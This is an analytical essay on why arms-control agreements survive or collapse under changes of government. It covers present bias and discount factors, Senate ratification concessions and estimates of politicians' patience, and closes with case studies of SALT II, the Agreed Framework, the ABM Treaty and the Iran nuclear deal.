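The treaty still fails if present bias is too strong. When countries enforce an ambitious treaty themselves by threatening to return to their old policies, β must exceed 1/δ − 1, where δ is the discount factor per term. If δ is 0.85, the minimum β is 0.18, which even a party that cares only about its own time in power would probably meet. If δ is 0.6, the minimum rises to 0.67.

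The model only partly fits arms control. Its effects are largest when most of the benefit goes to the country that acts, as with protecting a wetland. Much of the benefit of one country's military restraint goes to its rival, so a government would rarely want its successor to hold back alone and would want a treaty that binds the rival too.

The rival may also be more willing to sign when it is unsure who will govern next. Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes arms agreements more likely because it makes states less certain of their beliefs about an enemy. A state that is 90% sure its opponent would cheat won't negotiate. If a change of leader or a political crisis lowers that to 50%, a treaty with strong inspections becomes worth the risk. In late 1986, for example, a year before Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the missile treaty, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's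 falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections. On this argument, the turnover that makes a government less reliable may also make its rival more willing to negotiate, although the treaty then depends even more on inspection.

### What doves pay for ratification

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and winning them can change what the treaty achieves. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why doves have to give up more to win these votes. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side were going to cheat, so her support for a treaty doesn't reassure senators who know less than she does. A hawkish president's support is more reassuring because he wouldn't sign unless he thought the cuts were safe.

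The dove can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who is an expert on defense. She usually has to offer something in return, most often more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still learn from the expert's endorsement even if they know about the bargain, because the expert would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties:

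| Treaty | President | Main concession | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I (1972)** | Nixon, a Republican | Submarine and bomber programs he already favored | The Senate approved the missile limits 88–2 |
| **SALT II (1979)** | Carter, a Democrat | A rise of about 4% in the defense budget | Carter withdrew it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| **SORT (2002)** | Bush, a Republican | Very little | The Senate approved it unanimously |
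| **New START (2010)** | Obama, a Democrat | $85 billion for nuclear modernization over ten years | The Senate approved it 71–26 |

In return for supporting Carter's treaty, Senator Sam Nunn wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 or 5% a year after inflation instead of the 3% Carter had requested. Obama first courted Senator Jon Kyl, who withdrew his support after the administration raised its offer. The administration then found another Republican, Bob Corker, to endorse Obama's treaty.

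The pattern fits the theory, but four treaties are a small sample, and the Democrats also faced worse relations with Moscow. Across all the major treaties since 1945, Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between Democratic and Republican presidents in how often the Senate approved their treaties, but they do find a difference in how much the presidents had to concede to win approval.

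Extra weapons spending can make a treaty harder to keep. If the added weapons on both sides lower R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, from 3 to 2.5, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.63. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, so the real effect may have been smaller.

Elections also affect when treaties come to a vote. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), Obama scheduled the New START vote after the 2010 midterms, which gave a few moderate Republicans political cover to support it. But in a December 2010 survey, 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

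### Whether an impatient government would pay

A government too impatient to keep a treaty might also be too impatient to put money and political effort into a better one. Inspections and ratification require that money and effort now, and the benefits come later.

For the leader in the example, however, the two decisions are quite different. With a four-year lag she can't make a credible agreement, so both sides build and she gets 1 point a year. If inspections cut the lag to two years, both sides can hold back and she gets 3. The extra 2 points a year are worth about 10 to her today, even though she counts only her own time in office. If the inspections took four years to set up, they would still be worth about 4, so she would give up as much as two years of the benefit for a system she may never see in operation. A leader in the last year of a final term would give up nothing, unless she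 cared about what happened after she left.

The financial cost is also small, and Coe and Vaynman call it negligible compared with the cost of arming. The political difficulty is greater. Carter resisted Nunn's demands for months before making most of the concessions. Governments can also put off the cost by setting a later start date, as present-biased governments do in Harstad and Kessler's model. But inspectors can't start work if every government leaves the preparations to the next.

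Sometimes others have already developed the means of monitoring a treaty before negotiations begin. The superpowers' spy satellites were in orbit before the SALT talks began. Daley describes an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. He warns that AI is moving too fast for a similar effort to take that long, and suggests short rounds of testing that could start before governments agree on anything.

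The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the response to a violation, because no inspection system can guarantee that a government will respond. A president who learns before an election that the other side is cheating may not want to admit that her treaty has failed. If she waits two years, the lag before a response grows from two years to four, and a rival as impatient as the leader in the example will cheat.

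## How the discounting of governments is estimated

The leader in the earlier examples discounts at 0.96 a year and has an even chance of re-election, but both numbers are invented. Economists have tried to estimate the real values from politicians' careers, government borrowing and time in office. None of these methods measures patience directly, and most rely on assumptions about what politicians want.

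### Why choices alone don't reveal patience

An analyst who sees a government build weapons can't tell from this alone whether the government is impatient or is more patient but faced a bigger temptation. For example, if mutual restraint is worth 3 and mutual building is worth 1, a government with a discount factor of δ = 0.4 builds when cheating is worth 5, and a government with δ = 0.7 builds when cheating is worth 9.

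Watching more governments doesn't help. In the standard models, chance influences affect each decision, so the share of governments that hold back shows how strongly they prefer restraint. A share of 73% means that restraint is worth 1 more than building on the model's scale, and 88% means that it is worth 2 more. Suppose restraint earns a reward of 4 next year, and 73% of governments hold back. If u is what restraint is worth to them this year,

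u + 4δ = 1.

With δ = 0.5, u is −1. With δ = 0.9, u is −2.6. Both pairs fit the data perfectly.

According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025), John Rust showed in 1994 that this problem is general, and Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice frequencies can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves a version that allows for present bias. The proof starts in the final period, when there is no future to consider, so choices reveal payoffs directly once the analyst has set the payoff of one option to zero. It then works backward. In each earlier period, the analyst can pick any discount factor, calculate what the future is worth, and attribute the rest of the preference to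 current payoffs, so every discount factor fits the observed choices with its own set of payoffs.

The usual solution is an exclusion restriction, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) defines as a variable that affects expected future payoffs but not current ones. Suppose a second group of governments has the same u, but their reward next year is 6 because the rival has offered them a better trade deal starting then. If 88% of them hold back, u + 6δ = 2. Subtracting the first equation, u + 4δ = 1, eliminates the unknown u and leaves 2δ = 1, so δ is 0.5.

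This works only if the trade deal has no effect this year. If it also made restraint more popular right away, the analyst would mistake some of that popularity for patience and overestimate δ.

Even a valid exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible value of δ. Suppose the second group instead gets 5 more next year and 5 less the year after, and its preference for restraint is stronger by 0.8. Then 5δ − 5δ² = 0.8, which has two solutions, δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.8. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that an exclusion restriction narrows the possible values to a finite number, but not always to one.

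Because of these difficulties, most studies fix the annual discount factor at a value between 0.9 and 0.99, according to Hao and colleagues. They add that several recent studies estimated it and found values below 0.9, which suggests that people and firms may be less patient than economists usually assume.

Present bias is even harder to measure. Abbring and colleagues find that data can pin down the product βδ quite precisely, but not β and δ separately, because the two have almost the same effect on choices. They suggest looking instead for people who pay to restrict their own future options. An arms treaty that binds a government's successors is not clear evidence of present bias, because it also binds the rival, which gives even a government without present bias a reason to sign.

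### Careers in Congress

*A Political Economy Model of Congressional Careers* (Diermeier, Keane and Merlo, 2005) estimated a discount factor for elected politicians, using the careers of 1,899 people who entered the US Congress between 1947 and 1993. In the model, members decide every two years whether to stay or leave, and House members can sometimes run for the Senate instead. Each option has a current payoff and a chance of leading to something better later, such as a Senate seat or a well-paid job.

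The estimated discount factor is 0.849 per two-year period, or about 0.92 a year. The standard error implies an annual range of roughly 0.90 to 0.94. The model accounts separately for death and electoral defeat, so the estimate measures how much members discount the future apart from the risk of losing office.

The identification problem affects this estimate. Former members who went into the private sector earned about $253,000 a year on average, in 1995 dollars, compared with about $120,000 in Congress. A member who stays despite the lower pay might be patient, or might just enjoy the job. Diermeier and colleagues attribute a good deal to enjoyment, estimating the non-financial rewards of being a senator at over $200,000 a year. Their model also includes variables that change later income without changing current pay, such as pension rules with thresholds for age and length of service,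 but they use these mainly to correct for members who don't run because they expect to lose. Their discussion of identification doesn't explain what identifies the discount factor, so the 0.92 may depend heavily on the model's other assumptions.

The re-election figures are better supported. House members who run again win 90.7% of the time. In the model, the chance for all members, including those who choose not to run, is 90.4%. The corresponding figures for senators are 81.8% and 80.8%.

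A House member who counts only payoffs received in office and leaves only by losing an election therefore has an effective discount factor of 0.849 × 0.904 ≈ 0.77 over two years, or 0.88 a year. A senator's is 0.89 a year, because senators are less likely to win reelection but run only every six years.

Individual cases vary widely around these averages. For a 48-year-old Democrat in her first House term in the late 1980s, with no scandal and no unusual political talent, the model estimates an 86.5% chance of re-election in a neutral political climate, 99% in a favorable one and 42.5% in a hostile one. Her effective discount factor is 0.92 a year in the favorable climate and 0.60 in the hostile one. This gap is far wider than the uncertainty about her ordinary impatience.

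Diermeier and colleagues also simulate a limit of four terms in the House and two in the Senate. The limit reduces the value of a House seat by about 40%, and the share of House members who run for a second or third term falls from 94% to 82%. More members would leave years before the limit forced them out, because they would have less to gain by staying. These results are predictions of the estimated model, so they are not separate evidence that members look that far ahead.

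### Governors

Two studies of American governors use similar methods but don't estimate how patient governors are.

Sieg and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating a Dynamic Game of Gubernatorial Elections*, study governors who may serve two terms. A governor whose own views are too extreme for the voters can win a second term by moderating his policies in the first. In the model he does this if he has to move his policies no further than γy from his own views, where γ is his discount factor and y is the benefit of another term in office. Only the product γy affects his choice, so γ and y can't be estimated separately from the data.

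Sieg and Yoon deal with this by setting γ to 1, and estimate y at 0.57 for Democrats and 0.60 for Republicans. The model would predict exactly the same behavior with γ at 0.5 and y doubled. About a third of the politicians in each party are willing to moderate, so many of them care about the next term, but the estimates can't show whether they are patient and value office mildly or are impatient and value it highly.

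Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, ask how much harder elections make governors work. They set the voters' discount factor at 0.85 per four-year term, or about 0.96 a year. Their estimates of the model's other parameters stay the same when they try other values, so the data contain no information about the voters' discount factor. They don't discount governors' payoffs.

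In the model, some governors work hard only if they dislike the effort less than they value the improvement in their chance of re-election. Hard work raises that chance from 45% to 72%. Governors who cared half as much about the next term would behave the same way if they also disliked effort half as much.

Aruoba and colleagues' data are still useful for estimating the risk of losing office. Of the first-term governors, 61.3% won a second term. Governors who didn't run are counted as having lost, since most of them seem to have expected defeat. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.85 per four-year term, a first-term governor's effective discount factor is 0.85 × 0.613 ≈ 0.52 per term, or 0.85 a year.

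### Government debt

Borrowing gives a government money to spend now and leaves the repayment for later, so heavy borrowing at high interest suggests impatience. Economists estimate this impatience using models in which a government can default. Lenders charge more when they think default is likely, and the extra interest over a safe bond is called the spread. A patient government would stop borrowing before its spread rose very far. The modeler tries different discount rates and default costs until the simulated government has the same average debt and spread as the real one.

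*Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2017) reports that models of emerging economies generally need a discount factor below 0.95 per quarter, or 0.81 a year. Models of rich countries use at least 0.99 per quarter, or 0.96 a year.

Chatterjee and Eyigungor doubt that citizens are so impatient, and ask whether elections could produce the same borrowing. In their model, two politicians compete for power, and whoever is in office diverts some public spending to private use. Elections come every four years on average. In the simplest version with elections, the incumbent always has an even chance of winning.

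They fitted several versions to data from Mexico, Peru and Turkey:

| | Mexico | Peru | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual discount rate needed without elections** | 17.4% | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| **Annual discount rate used with elections** | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| **Volatility of spreads, observed** | 2.50 | 1.96 | 2.20 |
| **Volatility without elections** | 0.33 | 1.37 | 0.43 |
| **Volatility with even odds at every election** | 0.33 | 1.41 | 0.43 |
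| **Volatility with even odds, and good and bad periods of growth** | 0.66 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| **Volatility when re-election also depends on growth** | 1.70 | 3.20 | 1.59 |

(Volatility is the standard deviation of the spread, in percentage points.)

The simplest model with elections fits the debt figures as well as the model without elections. Someone looking only at average debt and spreads couldn't tell a ruler who discounts at 17% from a politician who discounts at 5% and may lose the next election.

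The movement of spreads over time can help tell them apart. If voters punish slow growth, a leader in a slump expects to lose office, cares less about the future and borrows more, which raises the spread. In Mexico and Turkey, this link accounts for most of the improvement in the model's fit, which is reasonable evidence that turnover causes some of the apparent impatience. The full model fits Peru less well because it makes the country's spreads far too volatile. Chatterjee and Eyigungor attribute this to missing spread data for the 1980s and early 1990s, when Peru's economy was especially unstable.

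For arms control, it matters a great deal which explanation is right. In the full model for Mexico, a politician out of power gets only 16% as much from public spending as one in power. Using that figure, a 5.1% discount rate and even odds at each election, the weights on future spending are:

| | In one year | In four years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politician who may lose and regain office** | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
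| **Ruler without elections who discounts at 17.4%** | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The politician and the ruler give almost the same weight to what happens a year from now, but the politician gives five times as much weight as the ruler to what happens in 20 years. Like the parties in Aguiar and Amador's model, she expects to return to power, so a threat of permanent retaliation would worry her much more than it would worry the ruler.

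### Survival in office

Records of when leaders took and left power give a cruder measure. Dividing the number of times a country's leaders left office by the total years they served gives the average chance of leaving in a given year. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives the annual survival probability.

The Cold War rivals make a convenient example. Nikita Khrushchev became first secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in September 1953, and Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president in December 1991. In those 38.3 years, seven American presidents left office, from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan, and so did five Soviet leaders. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.96 a year for both, the effective discount factors are:

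- **American president:** (1 − 7/38.3) × 0.96 ≈ 0.78
- **Soviet leader:** (1 − 5/38.3) × 0.96 ≈ 0.83

The autocratic Soviet leader is estimated to be slightly more patient than the president, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few departures from office, the president's true survival probability could plausibly be from 0.62 to 0.93, and the Soviet leader's from 0.70 to 0.96. A proper comparison would need many more countries.

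The averages also describe individual leaders badly. A president is unlikely to lose office in the year after an inauguration and certain to leave at the end of a second term. Leonid Brezhnev ruled for 18 years, but his successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, took over at 68 and 72 and died within 15 and 13 months. If these two cared only about their own time in power, they had a shorter horizon than almost any newly elected president.

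The estimate also depends on whether one counts leaders or parties. The White House changed parties only four times in the same period, and the Communist Party lost power once. Counting parties raises the American figure from 0.78 to 0.86 and the Soviet one from 0.83 to 0.93. Even 0.86 is too low for an American party, which can expect to return to power. Chatterjee and Eyigungor faced the same difficulty in deciding which changes of leader mattered for a country's economy, and settled on an average of eight years in office.

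### Official discount rates

Governments also publish discount rates, which civil servants use to decide whether a new railway or flood barrier is worth its cost. The British Treasury adopted a rate of 3.5% a year in the 2003 edition of its manual, the Green Book, and kept it in later editions, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away. The US government used 7% in its 1992 guidance on public projects, and in 2003 it asked officials to assess regulations at both 3% and 7%.

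These rates are instructions for how officials should compare costs and benefits, not measurements of how politicians behave. Half a percentage point of the British rate is pure preference for the present. Two points reflect an expectation that people will be richer in the future, so an extra pound will matter less to them, and another point allows for catastrophes that would wipe out a project's benefits. For effects on health, the Treasury leaves out the allowance for growing wealth and uses 1.5%. The same reasoning could apply to security, since being richer wouldn't reduce the harm people suffered in a nuclear war.

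The American figure of 7% is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. The idea is that a public project should do at least as well as the private investment it displaces.

These rates are poor evidence of a government's patience. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the American guidance on regulations with a version that used 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version, which used higher rates. The change reflected a disagreement about how to judge regulations and doesn't imply that the American government had suddenly become much less patient.

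### The estimates compared

The table puts the main figures on an annual basis. The last three columns show each decision-maker's discount factor over a detection lag of two, four or eight years. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, restraint holds if that factor is at least 0.5.

| Decision-maker | Where the figure comes from | One year | Two years | Four years | Eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
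| **British official rate (3.5%)** | Official guidance | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| **Politician in the debt model, ignoring elections (5.1%)** | Assumed | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| **American official rate (7%)** | Official guidance | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| **Member of Congress, ignoring elections** | Estimated from careers | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| **Peru, model without elections** | Fitted to debt | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
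| **House member, with election risk** | Careers and re-election rates | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| **Mexico, model without elections** | Fitted to debt | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| **First-term governor, with election risk** | Assumed rate, actual re-elections | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| **Soviet leader, 1953–1991** | Assumed rate, actual tenure | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| **Turkey, model without elections** | Fitted to debt | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
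| **American president, 1953–1991** | Assumed rate, actual tenure | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

If the rival responds within two years, all of these decision-makers are patient enough. If the response takes four years, the president falls short, and the Soviet leader and Turkey narrowly miss. At eight years, only the decision-makers in the top four rows are patient enough, and none of those rows includes the risk of losing office.

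A bigger temptation makes the test much harder to pass. If the payoff from cheating is 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.75. All eleven still pass with a one-year lag, but five, including the governor and both Cold War leaders, fail with a two-year lag.

The elected politicians near the bottom have low discount factors mostly because they may lose office. Without that risk, their discount factors, whether estimated or assumed, are between 0.92 and 0.96 a year. The low figures therefore apply only to leaders who give no weight to what happens after they leave. In the earlier example, a weight of about 5% was enough to sustain the agreement.

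### From careers and debt to security

A member of Congress deciding whether to run again mostly weighs her own income and satisfaction. An arms agreement affects her reputation and the safety of a whole country, including her children. She might discount the future very differently in the two cases. Hao and colleagues cite a review by Frederick and coauthors that found large differences in discount factors between contexts and between groups of people.

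The debt estimates come from emerging economies that paid high interest, so they aren't a good guide to how the US or Chinese government discounts the future. They also depend on how much a politician gains personally from controlling public money, and a leader can't divert part of a lower risk of war to herself as she can part of a budget.

Debt and arms can also differ in their timing. In the running example, cheating brings its benefits at once, so an impatient leader is more likely to cheat. In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model, by contrast, a default does harm immediately and frees up money only later, so a leader who expects to lose the next election has less reason to default. They suggest that this could explain why unpopular governments often put off a default and why a change of leader often triggers one. Many weapons programs also cost money for years before they produce anything.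 A leader with a short horizon might leave such a program to her successor, and her impatience would then help to preserve an agreement.

Time horizons may also change with the situation. *Shifting Horizons* (Dvir 2021) uses experiments and data on leaders in international conflicts from 1918 to 2015 to study what makes horizons longer or shorter. The results suggest that both personal disposition and circumstances matter. If so, an average taken from routine decisions could be badly wrong for a crisis. Dvir also argues that people with short horizons consider fewer options. The grim-trigger calculation assumes that a leader compares restraint with building, but a leader under pressure might never seriously consider restraint.

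Another weakness of the tenure figures is that they don't account for how a leader's actions affect her survival in office. In Aruoba and colleagues' study, hard work raised a governor's chance of re-election by 27 percentage points. If keeping or breaking an arms agreement had a similar effect on votes, that could easily influence a leader's choice more than her ordinary discounting does.

A direct estimate for security would need its own exclusion restriction, something that changes what a leader expects later without changing what she or her country gains today. Term limits nearly meet this requirement because they shorten a leader's future in office without altering the military balance. Conconi and colleagues found more conflict between democracies when a leader was in a final term. But a term limit removes the hope of re-election and the fear of dismissal along with the later payoffs,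 so the comparison shows that leaders respond to their prospects in office but doesn't reveal their ordinary discount factor.

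## Agreements that ended after a change of government

In four American cases, the president who gave up a predecessor's arms agreement had at least two years left in his term, and he or his advisers had usually disliked the agreement from the start. These facts cast doubt on the obvious explanation that elected leaders drop such agreements because they have short time horizons.

| Agreement | Concluded under | Next presidential election | Given up by | Time left in his term |
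|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT II** | Carter, June 1979 | 16 months later | Reagan, May 1986 | 2.7 years |
| **Agreed Framework with North Korea** | Clinton, October 1994 | 24 months later | George W. Bush, November 2002 | 2.2 years |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** | Nixon, May 1972 | 5 months later | George W. Bush, December 2001 | 3.1 years |
| **Iran nuclear deal** | Obama, July 2015 | 16 months later | Trump, May 2018 | 2.7 years |

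### SALT II

SALT II would have run until the end of 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it limited each side to a combined total of 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 2,348 missile launchers in December 1979, not counting bombers, so it would have had to scrap some. But the treaty also left room for more land-based missiles with several warheads. Reagan (1986) complained in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the United States had 550 launchers for such missiles and the Soviet Union about 600, and that each could have gone up to 820.

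Carter hoped for a Senate debate early in 1980 and a vote that spring, as Southerland reported in *Delay on SALT*. The vote would have come about six months before the election. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January Carter asked the Senate to wait. According to the White House (1980), he still believed that ratification was in the country's interest.

The treaty may have been doomed before the invasion. Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 votes, well short of two-thirds. Rowny opposed the treaty, so he isn't a neutral witness. But a press report in the CIA's files shows that people in Washington disagreed even then about whether the treaty was already failing before the invasion.

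After Reagan won the 1980 election, his administration told Moscow in 1981 that it did not intend to ratify SALT II, according to a *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer* of the National Security Council staff. Yet in 1982 he promised not to undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He kept to its limits for four years, partly because doing so required little sacrifice. When the navy brought a new missile submarine into service, it could stay within the limits by scrapping an old one.

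In April 1986, Gregg and Watson, two aides to Vice President George H. W. Bush, wrote in *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)* that the United States would pass one of the treaty's limits that November, when the air force equipped its 131st bomber with cruise missiles. The country would have no old submarines left to give up in exchange, so to stay within the treaty it would have to cut up what they called "perfectly good systems".

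Reagan publicly blamed Soviet cheating. He accused Moscow of deploying a forbidden new missile, encrypting data from missile tests and building an illegal radar. His officials disagreed about how serious the violations were. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from the spring of 1986, Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, says that the Soviets were over the total by about two submarines' worth of launchers. Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead later argues that they had kept to the numerical limits. Adelman answers that, as with the tax code, obeying some provisions isn't enough.

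Adelman also warned that the longer Reagan observed SALT II, "the more it becomes the Reagan treaty and less the Carter treaty". His warning is close to direct evidence that the change of government mattered because the new government had different preferences.

Dislike of the treaty, the alleged violations and the rising cost of compliance explain Reagan's decision to give up the limits better than impatience does. The timing does fit the theory about final terms, since he observed the limits throughout his first term and gave them up in his second. But an impatient leader would break an agreement for a quick gain, and Reagan gained very little. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from April 1986, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calls the proposals under discussion "a wash" and doubts that they would affect the military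 balance. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired five months before Reagan's announcement.

Moscow didn't retaliate permanently. Reagan promised not to deploy more strategic launchers and bombers than the Soviet Union, and the two governments signed the INF Treaty about a year after the 131st bomber put the United States over the limit.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

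Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and let international inspectors monitor the shutdown. In return, the United States supplied fuel oil and promised to arrange two civilian nuclear reactors. Clinton's negotiators signed it 18 days before midterm elections in which the Republicans, many of whom opposed it, won both houses of Congress. Because it wasn't a treaty, it needed no Senate vote, and a later president could abandon it without one.

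George W. Bush began his presidency with a review of policy toward North Korea. In February 2001, according to NTI, North Korea threatened to leave the agreement if he changed Clinton's policy, and the United States replied that it would honor the agreement. Senior American officials acknowledged that year that North Korea had met its obligations, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. But by March 2002, Bush had used a national security waiver to avoid certifying to Congress that North Korea was complying, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported.

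American intelligence agencies then concluded that North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The freeze covered only plutonium, but North Korea had also pledged in the Agreed Framework to carry out a 1992 declaration that ruled out enrichment, so it was breaking at least the spirit of the deal.

John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter" the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The United States stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. By the end of December, North Korea had begun restarting Yongbyon and expelling the inspectors. In 2004, American officials thought North Korea might have made four to six bombs from the plutonium, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Earlier estimates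 were one or two.

North Korea's cheating gave Bush a reason to act, but it didn't force him to give up the plutonium freeze. When Clinton faced suspicions in 1998 about an underground site at Kumchang-ri, he negotiated a visit. The Americans found empty tunnels, and the freeze continued. The evidence of cheating was much stronger in 2002, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a president who valued the freeze would have tried harder to save it.

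Impatience explains little here, because North Korea retaliated within weeks, when Bush had two years left in his term. His officials seem to have misjudged the response. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that they admitted the intensity of North Korea's moves surprised them. Because a leader who doesn't expect punishment acts just like one who doesn't care about it, this kind of misjudgment can look like a low discount factor.

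### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The SALT talks produced both the ABM Treaty and the first limits on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. Neither side could test or deploy more exotic defenses, but both could research them. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it.

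Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five months before he stood for re-election. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) shows that Nixon's officials supported it for incompatible reasons. Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought missile defenses were inherently dangerous and wanted to limit them permanently. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would eventually produce the better system. They had wanted 12 missile defense sites, but in August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. They expected a treaty to hold the Soviets to a level that Congress was willing to match while American research continued.

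Laird and Packard therefore wanted a treaty that the United States could leave. The Pentagon insisted on a withdrawal clause, over objections from the Soviets and from supporters of a permanent ban. It also insisted on the right to keep testing, although a complete ban would have made Soviet cheating much harder to hide.

Supporters of a treaty can be equally patient and still value it over different periods. Suppose two officials both have a discount factor of 0.96 a year. One believes the treaty makes her country better off by 2 points a year forever, so it is worth 50 points to her. The other believes it will help by 2 points a year for 30 years, until the new technology is ready, and then hurt by 2 points a year. To him, the treaty is worth about 35 points with a withdrawal clause and 21 without one.

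The clause is therefore worth nothing to her and almost 15 to him. If his discount factor were 0.90, it would be worth less than 1, because he would hardly care what happened after 30 years. Insisting on an exit that the country may not use for decades is a sign of patience. Maurer says supporters of a permanent ban had the shorter time horizon, because they assumed that whatever was good now would always be good. But that assumption was a belief about technology, and they may have cared about the distant future as much as anyone.

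The treaty gained new supporters in the 1980s, when advocates of disarmament came to see it as a basis for deep cuts in offensive weapons. Reagan tested its limits with his Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop missile defenses, but the technology wasn't ready. By the late 1990s, many of those who had been waiting for the technology believed it was ready.

The threat also changed in August 1998, when North Korea tested a long-range missile. Clinton tried to negotiate an amendment to the ABM Treaty that would allow a limited defense against small arsenals. Eric Edelman, a former American defense official, wrote for CSBA that the failure of those talks created the conditions for Bush's withdrawal.

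The 2000 election probably decided how the ABM Treaty ended, because Clinton stayed in the treaty when Russia refused to amend it, while Bush wanted a larger missile defense system and withdrew. But Republican opposition can't have been the only cause, since Clinton also wanted to change the treaty, and new technology and new threats would have put pressure on any president.

Cheating does not explain the US decision in 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty. Moscow had already dealt with its illegal radar from the 1980s, a step Edelman considers a condition for the agreements that followed. Impatience is also a poor explanation, since missile defenses cost money long before they protect anyone.

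Bush also gave notice before leaving the ABM Treaty, so the United States never received the payoff for cheating. Russia dropped START II, an earlier treaty that had never taken effect. But in 2002 the two governments quickly agreed on SORT, which committed each to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. A grim trigger would have ruled out this agreement, which Edelman attributes to goodwill left over from the 1990s.

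### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and to shrink its stockpile to 300 kilograms. It also accepted close inspection. The United States and other powers lifted many of their sanctions in return. Several of the limits would have expired after 10 or 15 years.

Obama concluded the Iran nuclear deal in his final term. On the most pessimistic assumptions, his effective discount factor was zero, meaning he gave no weight to what happened after he left office. Yet he put a great deal of political effort into an agreement whose main benefits would come later, so he must have cared about those benefits, or at least about his reputation. But he never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, where it would have had little chance of approval, so his successor was free to withdraw from it.

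Trump attacked the Iran nuclear deal during the 2016 campaign. Melnick and Smith quote him calling it the "highest level of incompetence" and claiming that Iran had ignored its terms from the start. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although it had slightly exceeded the one on heavy water in 2016. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and promised a more comprehensive solution.

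No new technology prompted the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, and Iranian cheating is a weak explanation for it. Trump had rejected the deal before he took office, when he had no time in power to protect, which strongly suggests that his preferences differed from his predecessor's. He also said he wanted better terms. If he meant it, his strategy resembles what Fearon describes, in which patient states hold out for a better deal and agreement becomes harder to reach.

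Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. That year Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who demanded more sanctions relief as a condition of reviving the deal. According to Melnick and Smith, the withdrawal had helped hardliners like him to win. Both countries now had leaders who wanted more from the other than their predecessors had accepted.

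Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then barred inspectors from them. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported before the signing that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently.

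Iran and the United States missed a 17 August deadline to agree on Iran's nuclear program and sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks were still possible if Washington was serious. An Iranian naval commander said the strait was still closed.

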